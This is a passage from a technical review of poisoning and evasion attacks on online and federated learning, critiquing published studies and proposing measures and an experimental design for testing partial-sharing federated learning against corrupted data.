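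Attacks on neural networks can also keep working after some changes to the model. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that inputs altered to fool the model from one pass over the training data remained partly effective against the models from later passes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that attacks still transferred after the model was completely retrained from a different random starting point. When the attacker designed each input to fool several such models at once, the success rate approached that of attacking the target directly.

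A federated client collects several versions of the model by taking part. But successive versions of one model resemble each other more than separately trained models do, so each may add less to the attack. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) studies an owner who replaces a leaked model with a new version designed to resist attacks built from all earlier ones. This defense helps only while the new version stays secret, but a federated server sends every new version to the clients.

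Attacks are also harder because each input arrives only once. In *Online Adversarial Attacks*, Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who, to avoid detection, may alter at most $k$ of $n$ inputs and must decide whether to alter each one as it arrives. This resembles the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one by one and cannot call back anyone already rejected.

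The Virtual+ attack works in two phases. The attacker first watches part of the stream without altering it, and uses a substitute model to list the $k$ inputs that would have been most damaging to alter. The attacker then alters any new input that would do more damage than the least damaging one on the list, and updates the list each time. If the inputs arrive in random order and the attacker can judge the damage exactly, the expected total damage is at least 42.7% of what an attacker with perfect foresight would achieve for $k = 2$, and at least 47.7% for $k = 4$.

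In practice, the method's results were much closer to those of perfect foresight. The table gives the percentage of attacks on CIFAR-10 that succeeded when the attacker could alter 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, changing each in a single step.

| Choice of images | Ordinary models | Models with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.2 | 32.5 |
| Virtual+ | 85.2 | 91.7 |
| Perfect foresight | 86.5 | 97.2 |

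Adversarial training protected most images, but an attacker who could choose which images to attack found the vulnerable ones almost every time. Average accuracy under attack can therefore greatly overstate how safe a streaming system is. The MNIST results are less reliable, because in one set of tests choosing at random beat choosing with perfect foresight, which should be impossible. Mladenovic and colleagues also kept the target model fixed and shuffled the inputs. If the stream drifted, the list from the first phase could become outdated.

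*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) applied selective attacks to forecasts of household electricity use a minute ahead, a problem close to the running example. The attacker knows the model but sees only recent data. It attacks when the model's prediction interval is unusually wide compared with recent ones, which happened in fewer than 10% of time steps. The root mean squared error at the attacked steps was up to 2.42 times that of an earlier method that ignored the intervals.

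Much of this difference may not come from the alterations. The paper describes the attacked steps as those where the model is most confident, but their wide intervals would normally indicate low confidence. Many of these steps fell in periods of peak demand, when forecasts are probably worse even without an attack, and the comparison does not include the error at the same steps without one. With one attack method on one dataset, tripling the permitted alteration raised the selective attack's error only from 0.253 to 0.297, while the earlier method's error doubled from 0.117 to 0.237. Much of the selective attack's error was therefore probably present without the alterations. The forecasting model also stopped learning before the attack began.

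*Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) found that models that use several recent inputs for each prediction are more robust when that window of inputs is shorter, since each altered input then affects fewer predictions.

Adversarial training is harder on a stream because it normally needs many passes over the data. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) tests it on five tree-based classifiers that detect intrusions in network traffic. Each classifier classified a record, learned from it, and then learned from a copy altered to fool the updated classifier. The best two scored 99.3% on clean records and 98.5% under attack, and the worst fell from 98.6% to 93.3%.

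These figures come from a weak test. The search changed only one feature at a time and stopped at the first success, so a larger attack budget made no difference. Nwokoye and colleagues also froze the classifiers before attacking them and used records the classifiers had already learned from. The most useful result for an online system is that, while the stream was running, the two best classifiers were less accurate on clean records with adversarial training than without it, and their accuracy varied more.

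### When altered inputs re-enter training

An evasion attack on an online client becomes input poisoning if the client later trains on the altered input, even with the correct label. Training with the correct label is much like adversarial training, so the update can repair the model, depending on what the attacker does next.

Suppose the attacker alters the inputs of every client in the running example so as to exaggerate the predictions. It shifts every entry by 0.1, upwards if the prediction is positive and downwards if it is negative. The clients train on the altered inputs with the true values, so they learn to predict less for the same input. On average, each weight settles at its true value times

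$$\frac{r + a\,m}{r + 2a\,m + a^2} \approx 0.81 ,$$

where $r = 0.7$ is the average input variance, $a = 0.224$ is the shift in the prediction of the original model, and $m \approx 0.67$ is the average size of $\mathbf{w}^{\star\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$ for Gaussian inputs. At a step size of 0.1, the model makes most of this adjustment within about 30 rounds. The table gives the resulting mean squared errors, ignoring random scatter. In the last column, the attacker reverses the direction and pulls predictions towards zero, or past it if they are small.

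| Model trained on | Clean inputs | Exaggerating attack | Reversed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.015 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Inputs altered by the exaggerating attack | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.119 |

Training on the altered inputs removes most of the damage as long as the attack continues unchanged. If the attack stops, the adjusted model performs worse than the original, and if the attacker reverses direction, its error is almost twice what the original model's would have been. An attacker can therefore let the model adapt and then change the attack.

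If the attacker picks the direction at random each time, the model has little to learn. The weights shrink by about 7%, the error under attack falls only from 0.065 to 0.062, and the clean error rises to 0.018. The drop in error under attack and the rise in clean error are also smaller when few clients are affected. When five of the 50 clients have exaggerated inputs, under full sharing, those clients' error falls from 0.065 to 0.055 and the clean error rises by only 0.0005.

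*How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?* (Wang, Sahay and Brinton, 2023) studies attacks on a neural network that recognises types of radio signal. Malicious clients altered their own training data to fool the current shared model, then trained on the altered data. One such client making weak alterations was enough to damage the shared classifier, and the damage grew in proportion to the number of malicious clients.

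A follow-up, *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning Based Signal Classifiers* (Wang, Sahay and colleagues, 2023), attributes the harm to excessive adversarial training, which makes the model adapt to heavily altered signals and perform worse on normal ones. The malicious clients in these tests trained only on altered signals. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, every client kept half of its data clean, which helps explain why a similar procedure made their models more robust.

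The follow-up also proposes a defence in which the server runs each client's model on a small dataset held by the server, compares the outputs, and excludes clients whose outputs differ too much from the rest. The threshold adjusts over time, so the defence does not require information about how many attackers there are or when they start. Accuracy was about 74% with similar client data and 63% with dissimilar data. Existing defences without that information reached 52% and 39%.

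Any repair also requires the true label to arrive. A spam filter may treat a message as legitimate if the user does not report it. If a spammer's altered message gets through and the user ignores it, the filter trains on it with a false label, and similar messages become more likely to pass.

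## What a study would have to measure

No published study appears to have tested PSO-Fed under data poisoning, label poisoning or evasion, although Lari and colleagues suggested such tests in 2024. The closest work concerns other systems. In *Detection and Mitigation Data Poisoning Attacks in Multimodal Online Federated Learning* (2026), Wang, Zhong and colleagues analysed how much data poisoning harms learning when each client learns from several kinds of sensor, and tested a method for detecting and mitigating it on two human activity datasets. In their search-ranking experiments, Wang and Zuccon also poisoned a system that was learning from a stream. In *Resilient Distributed Diffusion in Networks with Adversaries* (2020), clients use the same kind of update rule as in the running example but exchange results with their neighbours, and the attackers falsify messages. None of this work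 examines partial sharing, so it does not show whether exchanging fewer parameters helps against corrupted data.

The running example is small enough to test this on a laptop.

### Paired runs

Each test needs two runs, one clean and one attacked, with the same initial model, inputs, noise, server selections and sharing pattern. The attacker's random choices come from a separate random number generator, so switching on the attack doesn't change the other random choices. Any difference between the runs is then due to the attack, and much of the ordinary noise cancels when they are compared.

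The clean run also measures how much error occurs without an attacker. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) uses such a baseline for attacks on an image classifier, reporting how often the model makes the attacker's desired mistake when no clients are malicious.

A run could have 1,000 clean rounds, 1,000 rounds under attack and 1,000 clean rounds for recovery. Even at a step size of 0.01, a thousand rounds are enough for the average model to cover more than 99% of the distance to its new resting point. The same 50 clients would face six attacks, each under full and partial sharing:

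- random noise in messages
- reversed labels
- noisy labels
- doubled inputs
- inputs altered only at prediction time
- inputs altered at prediction time and then used for training

Running all the attacks on one system matters because researchers usually evaluate data poisoning and model poisoning separately, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their work on the FLPoison benchmark.

| What to vary | Suggested values | Why |
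|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients out of 50 | 1, 5, 10, 20 | Bias grows in proportion to this number, and the error it adds grows with the square |
| Attack probability | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | Separates bias from random noise |
| Onset | Round 1, round 1,001 | An untrained model may react differently |
| Step size | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.2 | The attacks respond to it in different ways |
| Parameters exchanged | 1, 3, 5 | Tests partial sharing |
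| Heterogeneity | Same true parameters for all clients, or different ones | Robust rules look too good if honest clients agree |
| Genuine drift | None, sudden at 15 clients, gradual | Shows whether a defence mistakes change for an attack |

Testing every combination of factors would take 1,728 settings per attack. Only the step size and the number of exchanged parameters need testing in every combination, which takes 12 settings. The other factors can vary one at a time.

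A simple way to check the theory is to vary the attack probability. If malicious clients attack half as often, the error added by noisy messages should halve. The bias from reversed labels should also halve, but the error it adds should fall to a quarter.

### The measures

Let $H$ be the set of honest clients and $h$ their number. In round $t$, client $k$ predicts with its copy $\mathbf{w}_{k,t}$, and the server holds $\bar{\mathbf{w}}_t$. The average loss of the honest clients is

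$$L_t = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k\in H}\left(y_{k,t}-\mathbf{w}_{k,t}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}_{k,t}\right)^2 ,$$

where $y_{k,t}$ is always the true value. $L_t(\mathbf{w})$ is the same loss if every honest client uses the fixed parameters $\mathbf{w}$.

| Measure | Formula | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state error | Mean of $L_t$ over the last 500 attacked rounds | Lasting damage to honest clients' predictions |
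| Distance of the average model | $B=\lVert\mathbb{E}[\bar{\mathbf{w}}_t]-\mathbf{w}^\star\rVert$ | Bias, as opposed to scatter |
| Regret over honest clients | $\sum_t L_t-\min_{\mathbf{w}}\sum_t L_t(\mathbf{w})$ | Damage while the model is still moving |
| Error on altered inputs | $\frac{1}{h}\sum_{k\in H}\mathbb{E}\big[(y_k-\mathbf{w}_k^{\mathsf{T}}(\mathbf{x}_k+\boldsymbol{\delta}_k))^2\big]$ | Evasion, which leaves the model unchanged |
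| Worst client | Largest rise in any honest client's mean error | Harm that an average hides |
| Delay to detection | Round of the first alarm minus round of the first altered example | Attacks that stay hidden |
| Time to recovery | Rounds after the attack until the gap in $L_t$ between paired runs stays below 1% of its size | Damage that outlasts the attack |
| Honest clients wrongly excluded | Excluded honest clients divided by $h$ | Defences that punish unusual data |
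| Cost without an attack | Clean error with the defence minus clean error without it | The price of protection |

A study would have to measure the steady-state error of the server's model separately, because that model can behave differently from the clients' copies. Lari and colleagues measured it on a fixed set of 50 test examples. If those examples contain the usual noise, chance alone shifts the result by about 0.003, a fifth of the unavoidable error of 0.015. In a simulation $\mathbf{w}^\star$ is known, so the error can be calculated exactly as $0.015+0.7\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf{w}}_t-\mathbf{w}^\star\rVert^2$. The bias $B$ contributes $0.7B^2$, and most of the rest above 0.015 is scatter. A neural network has no $\mathbf{w}^\star$ to compare with, but the difference between the average predictions of the clean and the attacked model on the same inputs can replace $B$.

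Dong and colleagues define regret over honest participants only. That choice is also right here, because a malicious client doesn't need protection from its own labels. Regret is easy to compare across paired runs because the best fixed model depends only on the honest data, which are identical in both runs, so its loss cancels out of the difference. Under genuine drift, no fixed model is good, so it is fairer to measure regret against the best model for each round.

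*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that only 4% reported results for individual clients. Averaging over clients can hide large differences between them. In the running example, a server model with a bias of 0.2 adds 0.048 to the error of a client whose input variance is 1.2, but only 0.008 if the variance is 0.2. A study should average each client's error over many runs before looking for the worst-affected client, because a client can have a high error in a single run by chance.

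*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the final round alone is a poor measure of an attack, because attacks can be unstable from round to round. For scaled inputs, a few extreme runs can dominate the mean, so it would help to report the median and the share of runs with an error above 0.715, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero.

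### A trap in the network-wide error

Besides the server's test error, Lari and colleagues report a network-wide error, which averages the squares of the prediction errors that all clients, including malicious ones, compute during training. This measure is sound when attackers only falsify messages, because their own records stay accurate. Under label poisoning, though, a malicious client computes its error from the false label.

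Suppose 10% of the clients reverse their labels and every client predicts with the parameters $c\,\mathbf{w}^\star$. With average input variances and ignoring the slight variation in noise between clients, the network-wide error is

$$0.015+0.7\left[0.9\,(1-c)^2+0.1\,(1+c)^2\right].$$

A perfect model has $c=1$ and a network-wide error of 0.295. The attack drives the model to $c=0.8$, where the network-wide error is lowest, at 0.267, so the poisoned model appears to be better. Measured against the true values, however, the perfect model has an error of 0.015 and the poisoned one 0.043.

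The same flaw could make partial sharing look like a defence. The next table shows the earlier figures for the error that reversed labels add, alongside averages over all clients. All figures assume a step size of 0.1 and equal input variances of 0.7, and ignore random fluctuations in the server's model.

| Whose error, and against which labels | All five parameters exchanged | One parameter exchanged |
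|---|---|---|
| Server's model, true labels | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Honest clients' copies, true labels | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| All clients' copies, recorded labels | 0.129 | 0.041 |
| All clients' copies, true labels | 0.100 | 0.207 |

When error is measured against the recorded labels, partial sharing appears to remove two thirds of the damage. Much of that gain comes from malicious clients, whose copies of the model have more time to adapt to their false labels. When error is measured against the true labels, the average over all clients doubles. Honest clients benefit from partial sharing, but a new client that starts from the shared model would get the full error.

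False inputs cause the same problem. If a client records every input at twice its true value, $\mathbf{w}^\star/2$ fits its records perfectly, so a study has to compute the client's error using the true inputs as well as the true labels.

### Measuring a defence

A study has to set the alarm threshold on clean runs, for instance at one false alarm per 1,000 rounds, before it measures how long a detector takes to flag an attack. Making a detector more sensitive shortens this delay but also causes more false alarms, so delays are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate.

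A single honest client would be slow to notice reversed labels. Under full sharing at a step size of 0.1, its mean squared error rises by 0.014, but individual squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.024, so the client has to average almost 30 rounds before the rise reaches three standard errors. A study should also count detection time from the first altered example. In the accumulative attack by Pang and colleagues, accuracy collapsed in a single update, but a monitor that reacted only to the collapse would have missed the 1,000 preparatory updates before it.

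P V and colleagues count automatic recovery as part of robustness, alongside resistance to the attack. Once the attacker stops reversing labels, the bias in the server's model should shrink to a tenth of its size in about 32 rounds at a step size of 0.1, and in about 330 rounds at 0.01. With one parameter exchanged at a time, recovery at a step size of 0.1 should take about 41 rounds, because damaged copies keep reaching the server for a while. The added error is roughly the square of the bias, so it falls to about a hundredth in the same time.

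An experimenter can find out whom a defence excludes by recording which clients are attackers and withholding that record from the server. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) does this and reports separate acceptance rates for malicious and honest clients. A rule such as the median excludes no client outright, so the error of the most unusual honest clients is more informative in that case.

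A study would have to measure how much a defence raises the shared model's error when nobody attacks, and compare the resulting error with that of a client that learns alone. At a step size of 0.1, such a client has an error of about 0.019 in the running example, compared with 0.0156 for the shared model when nobody attacks. A defence that raises the latter by more than about 0.003 would therefore leave clients with a worse model than they could train by themselves. *Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-task Estimation* (2020) reports that error rose towards the level of clients that did not cooperate as the operator increased the number of attackers the algorithm should withstand from 0 to 5.

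The comparison applies to attacks as well. At this step size, reversed labels at five clients raise the shared model's error to 0.059, so an established client would do better to ignore that model. A new client with little data might still gain from joining. A study would also have to count computing time and network traffic against any gain.

### Comparing attackers with different powers

A label attacker changes one number per example, an input attacker changes five, and a message attacker changes the parameters themselves, so giving each attacker five clients does not make the attacks equal. The share of malicious clients also does not always reflect the share of false data. In one test in *Federated Art Chase*, two malicious clients had 9.8% of the weight in the average but relabelled only 2.2% of the images of circles as donuts. The trained model mistook 0.6% of test circles for donuts.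 Label flipping had little effect there until it reached most of the circle images.

The training attacks can be compared by displacement, the mean squared distance between the message a client would have sent and the one it does send. For a client with average variances and a step size of 0.1, reversing the label gives a one-step message a displacement of 0.139. Doubling the inputs gives 0.138 if the model is at $\mathbf{w}^\star$. A message attacker can produce about the same displacement by adding noise with a variance of 0.028 to each of the five parameters every time it sends a message.

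With these equal budgets and full sharing, five clients with reversed labels add 0.028 to the server's error through bias. Doubled inputs add 0.017, also through bias, and the noise adds 0.015, all of it through scatter.

The comparison holds only at that step size, because a smaller step shrinks the displacement caused by false data but not the displacement caused by message noise. The table shows the total added error, including scatter, for two ways of setting the noise.

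| Step size | Reversed labels | Noise fixed at a variance of 0.028 | Noise with the same displacement as reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.14 | 0.0014 |

At a step size of 0.01, message noise looks either five times as harmful as reversed labels or one-twentieth as harmful, depending on whether the study keeps the noise fixed or matches the displacement. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first shows what an operator gains by changing the step size, and the second shows whether the direction of the false updates matters.

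A study would also have to measure an attacker's budget over time. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker by how many tasks it poisons, how large each attack is, and whether the poison includes a systematic shift. The same description would suit a data stream, with rounds in place of tasks. It would distinguish the zero-mean noise in PSO-Fed's analysis from a constant shift of the same size, which does far more harm.

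The budget of an evasion attack is the largest permitted change per input and the number of predictions the attacker can reach. Displacement cannot measure this budget because evasion does not change any message. A study can still compare the harm with that of poisoning attacks by measuring the error added per prediction, averaged over the whole network. An attacker who can alter every input at five clients by 0.1 per entry adds an error of 0.05 per prediction at those clients, or 0.005 averaged over all 50 clients.

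### How many attackers are realistic?

Many studies assume more attackers than an operator is likely to face. *FedLAD* (2025) tests a defence against flipped labels with 20% to 80% of ten clients malicious. Chen and colleagues consider even 20% to 50% unrealistic for large networks of consumer devices, because breaking into so many devices is expensive. They also criticise tests that place a fixed number of attackers in every round. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round.

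Khan and colleagues make a similar point with a network of 342,477 Stack Overflow users, of whom the server picked 50 per round. With a realistically small share of malicious clients, the attack had no effect even on the plain mean. Most operators would be using the plain mean, since 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer no defence against poisoning.

Random selection protects a data stream less than the odds of repeated selection suggest. Chen and colleagues note that if the server picks 10% of clients each round, a given client has only a 0.001% chance of being picked in five particular rounds in a row. With hourly rounds, a client would wait about 13 years on average for such a streak. But a data poisoner under partial sharing does not need a streak, since its examples from other rounds count too. Attackers can also form a majority of the selected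 clients by chance. If five of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks five per hourly round, this happens about once every nine days.

The right share of attackers to simulate depends on who the clients are. Among 50 households, one to five attackers seem plausible, 10 would be a severe attack, and 20 would be a stress test. A simulation representing a million phones needs at least 1,000 clients so that it can include an attacker share of 0.1%.

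### Letting the attacker respond

About 40% of the papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used simple attacks, such as random noise and flipped labels. Most of the attacks in the running example are similarly simple, so they are weak tests of a defence. They help show how the system responds, but a defence that stops them may fail against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

Suppose trusted software on each client reports how well the shared model fits that client's recorded labels, and the server excludes any client with a mean squared error above 0.1. Clients with reversed labels exceed 2 and are excluded immediately, so a test with a fixed attack would find no lasting damage. An attacker who knows the limit can record $0.6y$ instead of $-y$. The reported error is then 0.096, so the server keeps the client, and with five such clients the shared model settles at $0.96\,\mathbf{w}^\star$.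 This adds 0.001 to the error, compared with 0.028 from reversed labels without the defence. The defence still works well, but measuring the damage it lets through requires a test with an attacker who knows the limit.

The same limit would exclude the 15 households that installed solar panels in the earlier example, because the shared model's error for them rises by 0.39. A stricter limit would leave the attacker less room but exclude more honest clients. A study should therefore report both figures for several limits.

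Studies disagree about how much the attacker should be allowed to know. Khan and colleagues usually let attackers see the updates of all honest clients. Chen and colleagues object that, to see them all, a malicious client would have to wait for the slowest honest one and might miss the deadline for its own message. It makes sense to test both an attacker who sees everything, which gives a conservative upper bound on the damage, and one who knows the defence but sees only the data and models of its own clients. Both should be able to change their attack during the stream.

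Some defences need changes before such a test is possible. Khan and colleagues point out that methods comparing a client's update with its recent history do not suit networks where the server picks each client only occasionally.

### What the experiment should find

The table lists the calculated predictions for the running example. It assumes five malicious clients with typical input variances, except in the last two rows, where the attacker alters every client's inputs by 0.1 per entry.

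| Attack | When the step size rises from 0.01 to 0.2, under full sharing | When clients exchange one parameter instead of five | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in messages | Server's error falls from 0.33 to 0.035, with no bias | Server's error falls | The average model moves away from $\mathbf{w}^\star$, or a larger step makes the error worse |
| Reversed labels | Bias stays at 0.2, and scatter raises the error from 0.044 to 0.079 | Bias stays at 0.2 if input variances are equal | The bias changes with the step size or with sharing |
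| Noisy labels | Server's error rises from 0.016 to 0.040, with no bias | Average error of all copies against true labels rises | The average model moves away from $\mathbf{w}^\star$, or the average error falls |
| Doubled inputs | Average model stays at $0.85\,\mathbf{w}^\star$, and training stays stable | Average model moves to about $0.94\,\mathbf{w}^\star$ at a step size of 0.1, but training diverges at 0.2 | Partial sharing is as stable as full sharing |
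| Altered inputs, prediction only | Added error stays at 0.05 | No change | The added error depends clearly on either setting |
| Altered inputs that re-enter training | Model adapts faster but ends near the same point, with a clean error of about 0.04 | Same end point if input variances are equal | The clean error stays near 0.015 |

The prediction for reversed labels is the most important to test because, if it is right, partial sharing does not protect against poisoning in general. The clients in the test must have equal input variances, because with unequal variances partial sharing also changes how much influence each client has. If exchanging one parameter then brought the bias clearly below 0.2, partial sharing would defend against false labels, and the averaged equations behind the prediction would be wrong.
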